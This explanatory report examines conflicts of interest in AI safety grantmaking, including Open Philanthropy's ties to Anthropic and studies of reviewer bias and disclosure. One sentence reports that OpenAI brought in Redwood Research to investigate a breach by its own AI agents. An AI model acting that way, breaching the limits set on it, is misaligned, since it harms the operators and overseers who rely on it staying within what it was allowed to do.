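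People in the field defend its closeness mainly on the grounds that it saves time. Alex Altair, an independent researcher who had been recruiting for a new team, told Transformer that someone he already knows is much easier to assess than a stranger from the internet. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the safety organisation Apollo Research, pointed out that even the fastest conferences take about three months to publish a paper, which is a very long time in AI. Peer review in computer science also works badly, and some overworked reviewers use ChatGPT to write their reviews.

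These are decent reasons to publish without waiting for a journal, but weaker reasons to fund familiar people. Vetting a stranger takes time, but Karnofsky most wanted to avoid missing a great success, and that mistake is just as serious when the project is a stranger's.

Open Philanthropy has conceded part of this criticism. In October 2025, shortly before it changed its name, it acknowledged that it held "a concentrated share of AI safety philanthropic funding" and asked other donors to correct its blind spots, as Transformer reported in *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* Muehlhauser had defended the funder in a November 2024 forum post, *lukeprog's Quick takes*, writing that it had funded hundreds of people who disagreed with it on fundamental points, including whether AI poses catastrophic risks at all, and that its grantees often pushed for opposing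 policies.

Transformer is itself an example, because Coefficient Giving is its main funder, as both articles disclose. This funding evidently did not stop Transformer from publishing a critical article. Still, one of the better-known critiques of the funder's dominance appeared in a publication that depends on the funder, which gives the critique some support.

### Financial ties to Anthropic

Karnofsky joined Anthropic in January 2025, about nine months after leaving Open Philanthropy. He went to work on its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's rules for managing the risks of its models (Mathews and Goldman, 2025, *Anthropic hired president Daniela Amodei’s husband*). Moskovitz had invested in Anthropic's first large funding round, which raised $124 million. Muehlhauser, who was recommending AI grants, also sat on Anthropic's board for a time.

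Anthropic's staff are about to become very large donors. The company's shares began trading in November 2026 at a record valuation of $1.5 trillion. Its seven founders have promised to give away 80% of their equity, a pledge worth $112 billion at the offer price, and the company plans to put 5% of its shares into a public benefit fund (Pollard, 2026, *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*). If only 1% of the founders' pledge went to AI safety, that would be $1.12 billion, more than five times the $205 million in Transformer's count. Little of the staff's money has arrived yet, because many employees can't sell or give away most of their shares until spring.

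Karnofsky's main reason for tolerating friendships, the knowledge that comes with them, does not apply to shares. Working at Anthropic may bring such knowledge, but owning part of the company does not. A friendship also tends to bias a grantmaker towards one applicant, while a shareholding could affect the judgement of every project that might raise or lower the company's value, including projects run by strangers. And a shareholder can sell the shares or give them away, but nobody can reasonably ask a grantmaker to give up a friend.

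Groups that might check Anthropic's work are the most exposed to conflicts of interest. Karnofsky led development of the version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy announced in February 2026, which calls for outside reviewers with no financial interest in the company. Transformer reported that Karnofsky had noted that many Anthropic employees belong socially to the AI safety community and "could be a major source of donations" for the non-profits that might do the reviewing. METR, a non-profit that tests advanced AI models, refuses money from AI companies, their executives and people it works with directly on major risk decisions. The Center for AI Safety and two other non-profits had published no policy on gifts from AI companies' staff.

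Critics expect the money to favour groups that Anthropic is comfortable with. Holly Elmore, who runs PauseAI US, a group that campaigns to halt AI development, has accused Coefficient Giving of refusing to fund the group in order to serve Anthropic's interests. The refusal is weak evidence of this, since the funder turns down most proposals. Muehlhauser has written that AI companies are creating "enormous risks to humanity", that their precautions are inadequate and that people should criticise them more often. One would not expect someone protecting Anthropic to write this, although criticising AI companies is easier than funding their critics.

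Berger responded to the suspicion by saying, "We're definitely not the Anthropic Foundation." He told Smith that he didn't think Coefficient Giving had the same personal stakes as others in the rivalry between Anthropic and OpenAI. Most of the $7 billion it has given so far came from Moskovitz and Tuna, whose fortune comes largely from Facebook, so Anthropic's staff have not been paying for its grants. But Smith describes Coefficient Giving as a favourite of Anthropic's executives and a likely main channel for their giving. It will want their money, and Berger's answer does not address that incentive. The funder's written policy does not clearly cover it either, because the policy applies to the interests of team members, and donors are not team members.

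TNW's *The nonprofit that investigated OpenAI’s rogue agents runs on a $36m grant* raises another problem, so far only a forecast, that would remain even if every donor behaved perfectly. In July 2026 OpenAI brought in Redwood Research to help investigate a breach by its own AI agents. Redwood had received $36 million from Coefficient Giving the previous November. If money for this kind of work comes increasingly from AI shares, a fall in their price would shrink funding for scrutiny, perhaps just when the companies were cutting corners.

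### The opposite complaint

Oliver Habryka, who runs Lightcone Infrastructure, the organisation behind the discussion site LessWrong, thinks the funder became too careful. In the podcast *Bandwidth Rules Everything Around Me* (2025), he argued that Moskovitz grew more concerned about his reputation around mid-2023 or early 2024, and that this sharply limited what Open Philanthropy could support. In his account, a project had to be obviously safe for Moskovitz's reputation because staff had too little contact with Good Ventures, Moskovitz and Tuna's foundation, to argue for exceptions.

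Habryka has a stake as well, since by his account Lightcone could no longer get money from Open Philanthropy. The hosts admitted that the episode was one-sided. Open Philanthropy declined to record an episode of its own but sent a written response. It is undisputed that Good Ventures had announced it would leave a handful of areas, which made up less than 5% of its annual giving, and that Open Philanthropy apologised to the affected grantees.

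The motive is harder to establish. In the discussion under the podcast, one reader objected that Moskovitz had himself rejected "reputation" as an oversimplification. The reader tentatively suggested that Moskovitz also felt morally responsible for what his money did, and found it draining to answer for projects he had no time to examine. Habryka thought the broad outline still held. Though a severe critic, he added that Open Philanthropy would probably be good for the world if Karnofsky still ran it. He objects that the funder has stopped taking the risks "Hits-Based Giving" recommends, and he seems much less troubled by Karnofsky's friendships.

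Muehlhauser had answered an earlier round of these criticisms in his November 2024 post. He wrote that Open Philanthropy declined most opportunities, often because it was the wrong funder for them or had other priorities that quarter, and that most outside guesses about its reasons were wrong. He said it had put most of its AI money into training people and basic research, and less into campaigns for particular measures, because it was very unsure how large the risks from AI were and what would reduce them. It also advised more than 20 other philanthropists, and in the previous year had helped move tens of millions of dollars from donors other than Good Ventures.

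When pressed, Muehlhauser confirmed that Good Ventures did not consider itself the right funder for some kinds of right-of-centre AI policy work. He said this made little practical difference, because other donors had millions available and his team had found few projects good enough to recommend. Habryka doubted this, and estimated that Good Ventures still supplied at least 95% of the giving that Open Philanthropy influenced. Muehlhauser denied that, particularly for his own team. Both therefore accept that one donor's preferences ruled out some projects, but they disagree about how easily those projects could find money elsewhere.

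In his later comments, Muehlhauser explained why even good organisations can be short of money. Some are still looking for other funders, some wouldn't use extra money well enough to meet Coefficient Giving's standard, and some are waiting for a grantmaker to have time for them. He expected much of his team's new staff time to go into "active grantmaking", identifying a gap, outlining an organisation that could fill it and recruiting a founder. This suits a field with few good applications. But the person who recommends the grant may also have thought of the project and picked its leader, which gives them a reason to want it to succeed even if they had never met the leader before.

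## Where the two sides part, and what the evidence shows

Karnofsky and his critics agree that AI safety grantmakers often know the people they fund, and that this can bias them. They disagree about whether the knowledge gained through these relationships is worth the bias, whether disclosing a relationship to a colleague corrects for the bias, and whether a funder could find anyone without such ties who knows enough to judge. Most of the relevant research comes from medicine, venture capital and psychology laboratories, so much of the answer depends on how well the findings apply to AI safety grantmaking.

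### Knowledge and bias in medical research grants

The closest thing to a direct test is a study of the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the world's largest funder of biomedical research. Committees of working scientists score its grant applications, and the NIH funds them almost entirely in order of score. In *Expertise versus Bias in Evaluation*, the economist Danielle Li (2017) examined whether reviewers who work in an applicant's own area help or mislead these committees.

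A reviewer's bias should improve the chances of every applicant in their area, whereas a reviewer's knowledge should improve the chances of good applicants and worsen those of bad ones. To tell the two apart, Li needed to know how good each application was, including the rejected ones. Applicants for these grants have often nearly finished some of the research already, and they commonly publish it whether or not they win. Li matched each application to papers the applicant published on the same topic within a year of the review, too soon for the grant to have paid for them, and counted how often other scientists later cited those papers.

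She treated a reviewer as close to an applicant if the reviewer had cited the applicant's work in the previous five years. Because good scientists attract more citations, applicants with close reviewers may be better scientists than applicants with none. She therefore compared applicants reviewed at the same meeting who had the same number of close reviewers, but different numbers of permanent committee members among those reviewers. Permanent members have more influence than temporary ones but are similar as scientists.

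In an earlier draft, *Expertise vs. Bias in Evaluation* (2013), Li analysed 93,558 applications from 1992 to 2005, of which about a quarter won funding. Having one more permanent committee member close to an applicant raised the applicant's chance of funding by 0.7 percentage points. She attributed about 0.5 points of this to bias, roughly the gain from a quarter of a standard deviation increase in quality. But committees were over 50% more responsive to quality when a permanent member was close to the applicant.

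Li then estimated which applications would have won funding if committees had treated these applicants as strangers. About 2,500 decisions would have changed, and the funded research would have produced 2% to 3% fewer citations. The number of high-impact papers, which matters more to a hits-based funder than the average does, would have fallen by a similar proportion. In the published version, Li concluded that the benefits of expertise "weakly dominate" the costs of bias.

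This supports Karnofsky's view that a funder loses something by excluding the people closest to the work. However, the loss is small, and the ties in the study differ from those that worry his critics. NIH rules already barred an applicant's co-authors, advisors and colleagues from discussing or voting on the application, so Li measured the value of knowing the subject after many of the people who knew the applicant had been excluded. A funder could do the same by keeping specialists and asking housemates to withdraw. Friendship might still bring knowledge that a shared field does not, such as whether a founder finishes what they start, but Li's data can't show this.

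Her estimate also leaves out people who never applied. Li warned in the American Economic Association's *How can we make sure the best medical science gets funded?* (2017) that a student from a minority or a rural institution might decide not to enter a field that looks "very clubby". She told Love, in *When the Experts Are Biased*, that researchers who expect bias may put less effort into their work and their applications. If AI safety funding is as insular as its critics believe, this discouragement could be among the largest harms, and a study of submitted applications would miss it.

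### Close reviewers and unusual ideas

Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues (2016) got a different result in an experiment at an American medical school, reported in *Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier*. They collected 150 short research proposals on endocrine disease and recruited 142 of the school's researchers to score them from 1 to 10. They assigned 15 proposals to each evaluator at random and hid everyone's names. Evaluators whose own work was closest to a proposal's subject scored it about one point lower than evaluators whose work was furthest from it.

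The experimenters think specialists were harsher because they noticed more flaws, and found no sign that evaluators were protecting private interests. Li's result might differ because NIH reviewers knew who the applicants were, or because they talked to each other. But this is only a guess, since the two studies also differ in the kind of proposal and in how they measured closeness.

The second finding is less favorable to Karnofsky. Proposals that combined topics in ways rarely or never seen in the medical literature got lower scores, and the most novel fifth accounted for most of the penalty. This fits his claim that a conventional panel will tend to reject unusual projects, and it's a good reason to be wary of letting a rubric decide. But he also expects people close to a field to see promise where others don't, and in this study the penalty for novelty was about the same whether the evaluator's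 own work was near the proposal or far from it.

Boudreau and colleagues had no measure of the proposals' actual quality, so their study can't show whether the novel ones deserved their lower scores or whether the specialists were right to be harsh. Because the experiment hid the names, it also can't test the effect of personal ties.

Reviewers of any kind probably can't pick out the rare successes. In a 2015 study of more than 130,000 funded NIH grants, Li found that a review score one standard deviation worse was associated with 19% fewer high-impact publications, so the scores are informative. But Casadevall and his colleagues looked only at the top 20% and found very little difference between the best-ranked projects and the lowest-ranked in that group, according to Lab Manager's *Researchers*. Review could separate very good science from very bad science, but a hits-based funder has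 the harder task of choosing among the best proposals. If nobody can rank those reliably, a friend's enthusiasm for one of them deserves less weight than Karnofsky gives it.

A funder could test the value of personal ties by using the medical school's design. It would send each proposal to some reviewers who know the applicant and some who don't, record their scores before they discuss it, and compare both sets of scores with what the projects had achieved several years later. It would have to follow the rejected projects too. Achievement is hard to measure in AI safety, since citations are a poor sign that research has made a catastrophe less likely. But a panel could at least judge the results without knowing which reviewers had backed which project.

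### Investors who resemble each other

Karnofsky compares hits-based grantmaking with venture capital, where there is evidence on how investors' own ties affect their results. In *The cost of friendship*, Gompers, Mukharlyamov and Xuan (2016) found that venture capitalists who shared an ethnic, educational or career background were more likely to invest in a company together, and that these investments were less likely to succeed. The harm was greatest in early-stage investments, which most resemble hits-based grants.

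These ties are between investors, though, not between an investor and a founder. They are more like the ties among grantmakers with the same background, which critics of insularity complain about. Despite the paper's title, people with similar careers are also not necessarily friends.

Gompers and colleagues attribute similar investors' worse results mostly to poor decisions after the investment, so their finding isn't good evidence that such investors choose worse companies. The problem might therefore affect funders that take a board seat, as Open Philanthropy did at OpenAI, but not those that only provide money.

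In a European study, Taglialatela and Barontini examined 922 first rounds of joint investment between 2000 and 2009. Investors' prior ties alone did not significantly predict a successful exit, meaning a profitable sale of their stake, but their prior successful collaborations did. Knowing someone may therefore be useful mainly when it includes knowing how their earlier projects turned out, which AI safety funders often can't determine.

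### Open Philanthropy's review of MIRI

Open Philanthropy once came fairly close to comparing insiders with outsiders. In 2016 it considered a grant to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the non-profit that Karnofsky had criticized in 2012. MIRI studied highly theoretical problems, such as how a computer system could reason reliably about computations like its own. Few people understood this research well enough to judge it, so Open Philanthropy set up an unusually thorough review of five results that MIRI considered noteworthy.

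Two of four technical advisors reviewed each of the four written papers. Open Philanthropy also hired eight outside academics, seven professors and a graduate student, and published their anonymized reviews of the three papers that were already public. The fifth result was still confidential, so only one staff member and one advisor, Paul Christiano, reviewed it. That staff member spent about 100 hours trying to understand the research, and the staff and advisors then met for a day.

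Christiano had worked with MIRI. Open Philanthropy asked for papers by newer staff, partly because older papers might have included his collaborations. This reduced the conflict of interest but, unlike recusal, kept his knowledge available to the review.

Reviewers inside and outside Open Philanthropy mostly found the work "technically nontrivial, but unimpressive", though one paper impressed its outside reviewer. The advisors compared the total output to what an intelligent, unsupervised graduate student might produce in one to three years. Open Philanthropy had considered giving $1.5 million a year for two years, but it gave $500,000, a sixth of that total, and expected it would probably renew the grant a year later.

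So a grantee from the effective altruism community, with a past collaborator among the advisors, received much less than it might have. The case shows that a funder can find outside reviewers even in an obscure part of a young field, and that a tie doesn't guarantee a generous grant. It can't show how Open Philanthropy treated its other grantees, or whether $500,000 was the right amount. Some of the reasons for giving anything also came from inside the community. Open Philanthropy noted that MIRI seemed especially well aligned with its values.

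Christiano also tended to be the most optimistic of the advisors about MIRI. Open Philanthropy pointed out that he had thought about the relevant problems for the longest, and that his optimism might come from a deeper understanding. That is possible, but a past collaborator would also be likely to think well of the work, and a single case isn't enough to separate the two explanations, which took Li tens of thousands of applications.

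The outside reviewers also had a limited job, which was to help Open Philanthropy judge how much progress MIRI had made. Open Philanthropy relied on its own advisors and staff to judge whether the research would reduce the risk from AI. Computer scientists with no interest in that risk could check a proof, but it is harder to ask them whether the proof matters. A shared outlook would also do the most damage to that judgment. MIRI had predicted that the reviewers would probably be unimpressed without much more discussion than they had time for, whether or not it had made real progress.

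### What disclosure does to advice

Coefficient Giving's main protection is internal disclosure, and the best-known experiments on disclosure are discouraging. In *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005) asked people to estimate the value of a jar of coins and paid them for accuracy. Other participants advised them, some of whom had an interest in giving bad advice. The estimators did not discount biased advice enough, even when they knew about the conflict of interest. Disclosure could also make the advice worse.

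A made-up example shows how disclosing a conflict can leave people worse off. Suppose a jar holds $20. A conflicted advisor says $24, and the other person believes it, so their estimate is $4 too high. If the advisor has to disclose the conflict, they say $28. The other person grows suspicious and takes off $3, but their estimate of $25 is now $5 too high. Disclosure helps only if people discount the advice by more than the advisor further inflates it after disclosing.

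Cain's dissertation, *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, gives several reasons to expect people to discount conflicted advice too little. People can't easily guess how far a conflict has biased someone's advice, especially because most bias is probably unconscious. They also struggle to ignore a number once they have heard it. When researchers asked people to work out a date from their telephone number and then guess when Attila the Hun was defeated in Europe, the irrelevant date strongly influenced their guesses. And patients who accept that doctors in general may be biased seldom believe it of their own doctor.

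Some advisors may exaggerate strategically because they expect the listener to discount what they say. Others may exaggerate because they feel that a warning has given them moral permission to look after themselves. Later studies in *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2011) found that each mechanism can lead to more biased advice.

Other experiments have found better results from disclosure. Some researchers also argue that feedback, penalties and social norms reduce its bad effects outside the laboratory. Cain and Banker (2020), in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, reply that disclosure tends to succeed in experiments where it is unrealistically obvious that the advisor is lying on purpose. Cain is defending his own earlier result, but the objection applies well to grantmaking, because a biased investigator usually believes what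 they write.

Outside the laboratory, the evidence from laws that require drug companies to publish their payments to doctors is mixed. According to *Keeping a Clean Reputation* (2021), a Massachusetts law reduced prescriptions of several types of drug, both generic and branded. A federal law hardly changed average payments but concentrated larger sums on fewer doctors. In states that required public posting, payments fell for doctors who had accepted less than $100 and rose for those who had accepted more. Public disclosure may discourage minor ties but leave serious ones. The drop in prescriptions doesn't by itself mean that patients got better treatment.

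### Disclosure to a colleague

Unlike a stranger in a laboratory experiment, the manager who approves a grant has probably worked with the investigator for years, can ask questions, and can seek another opinion. The investigator has a reputation to protect and earns no commission on the grant. These differences should make disclosing a conflict of interest work better. But the manager may trust a familiar colleague the way patients trust their own doctor, and may find it unpleasant to reject a grant to the colleague's friend. Feedback is also weak in AI safety, so a manager who discounts the investigator's advice too little may never find out.

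In Li's theoretical model, a committee knows about the reviewer's tie to an applicant. Suppose the best other use of a grant is worth 10 units, and the reviewer gains a private benefit of 2 units if the favoured applicant wins. The reviewer will then recommend any project from that applicant that they expect to be worth more than 10 − 2 = 8. The committee can't tell from the recommendation whether a project is worth 9 or 14. It will follow the advice as long as the recommended projects are worth more than 10 on average, so it will fund some that are worth less. If the private benefit is large enough, the average drops below 10, and the committee ignores the advice and misses the good projects too.

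In this model the committee can use the disclosure to decide whether to listen, but not to tell which recommendations are bad. Li found the same general pattern when the committee didn't know about the tie. To do better, the committee needs information from someone else. Karnofsky's fifth safeguard, input from colleagues without a tie, is meant to provide it. Internal disclosure is valuable mainly if it leads to that second opinion.

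Coefficient Giving could test this with little effort by giving the same grant write-up to two colleagues, telling only one of them about the tie, and comparing their judgements. The difference would measure how much colleagues discount the advice when they know about the tie. It would be harder to test whether disclosure also makes investigators exaggerate, because the funder would have to vary whether investigators expect to disclose when they write, and its policy always requires disclosure.

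The *LTFF Conflict of Interest Policy*, a 2020 draft from the Long-Term Future Fund, relied more on public disclosure than on recusal. Fund members would recuse themselves if an applicant was a close relative or a romantic partner, including one from the past year. They could take part if the applicant was a housemate or close friend, but if they did and the grant went ahead, the fund would publish the tie. The draft defined a close friend as someone the member saw for roughly four hours a month, alone or in a small group. Ordinary friendship would require neither recusal nor disclosure. A separate policy covered grants to a member's own organisation.

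Several readers thought the policy was too lax. One asked why recusal would do much harm, since the conflicted member could still share what they knew and leave the vote to the others. The fund member who drafted the policy replied that, in practice, recused people stop arguing for a grant. Often only one or two members understood a project well enough to assess it, and the whole fund could spend no more than about an hour on each grant. An organisation whose staff could talk for hundreds of hours might pass that knowledge on, but a part-time committee could not.

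The answer rests on one person's experience, but it is plausible and a better argument against recusal than the one in "Hits-Based Giving". Because the argument is partly about limited time, Open Philanthropy had much less excuse than the fund did: it had full-time staff, and its MIRI review took far more than an hour.

Another reader objected to taking Open Philanthropy's secrecy as a model. Open Philanthropy mainly advised a few donors who could ask about private details, whereas the fund's many donors had only what it published. The drafter agreed about openness and hoped that donors would say if they thought a tie had led to a bad grant. The coin experiments suggest that donors would have trouble judging this from a single disclosure. Donors could still count disclosures over many grants, as riceissa did for Open Philanthropy in 2017, without having to guess how biased a particular person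 was.

### The supply of reviewers without ties

The case against strict recusal is strongest where nobody else can judge a proposal. In 2016 Open Philanthropy found two outside reviewers for most of MIRI's papers but only one for the fourth, because so few people had the right background. The fund member's remarks in 2020 suggest that the shortage continued. By comparison, Li's sample of NIH committees included 18,916 different reviewers, and the medical school experiment recruited 142 from a single university.

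A funder needs at least one person who understands the particular proposal, has no tie to the applicant and is willing to review it, so the number of such people matters more than the total size of the AI safety field. Suppose, for illustration, that 80% of the qualified people have a tie to the applicant, and that their ties are independent of one another. With two qualified people, the chance that at least one has no tie is 1 − 0.8² = 36%. With ten it is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89%, and with 20 it is about 99%. A modest increase in the number of experts can therefore make a strict conflict-of-interest rule much easier to follow, even if the share of experts with ties stays the same.

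Real ties cluster, so the true chances would be lower. If all ten experts share an office with the applicant, they are no better than two. Growth in the field therefore helps most when it happens elsewhere, such as in university departments far from the Bay Area. Open Philanthropy's 2021 and 2022 grants went partly to professors at many universities, so by then there were more such people to ask. Muehlhauser's claim that the funder has supported hundreds of people who disagree with it supports the same conclusion.

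But many of these people depend on the funder for money. A grantee with no tie to an applicant may still hesitate to criticize a project the funder obviously likes, and may be competing with the applicant for the next grant. The Long-Term Future Fund's draft included rivalry, along with affection, as a possible source of bias. Outsiders who want nothing from the funder avoid both problems, but they are the least likely to have thought much about risks from AI.

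Coefficient Giving's legal team must already be judging how scarce alternative reviewers are, since its choice of remedy depends partly on that. For each large AI grant, the funder could record how many qualified people it considered, how many had ties, how many refused, and whether an outside opinion changed the decision. If staff regularly approached a dozen people and found nobody suitable, Karnofsky's argument would still hold for AI safety. If they usually found someone within three attempts, the funder would have little reason to accept a friend's recommendation without an independent review.
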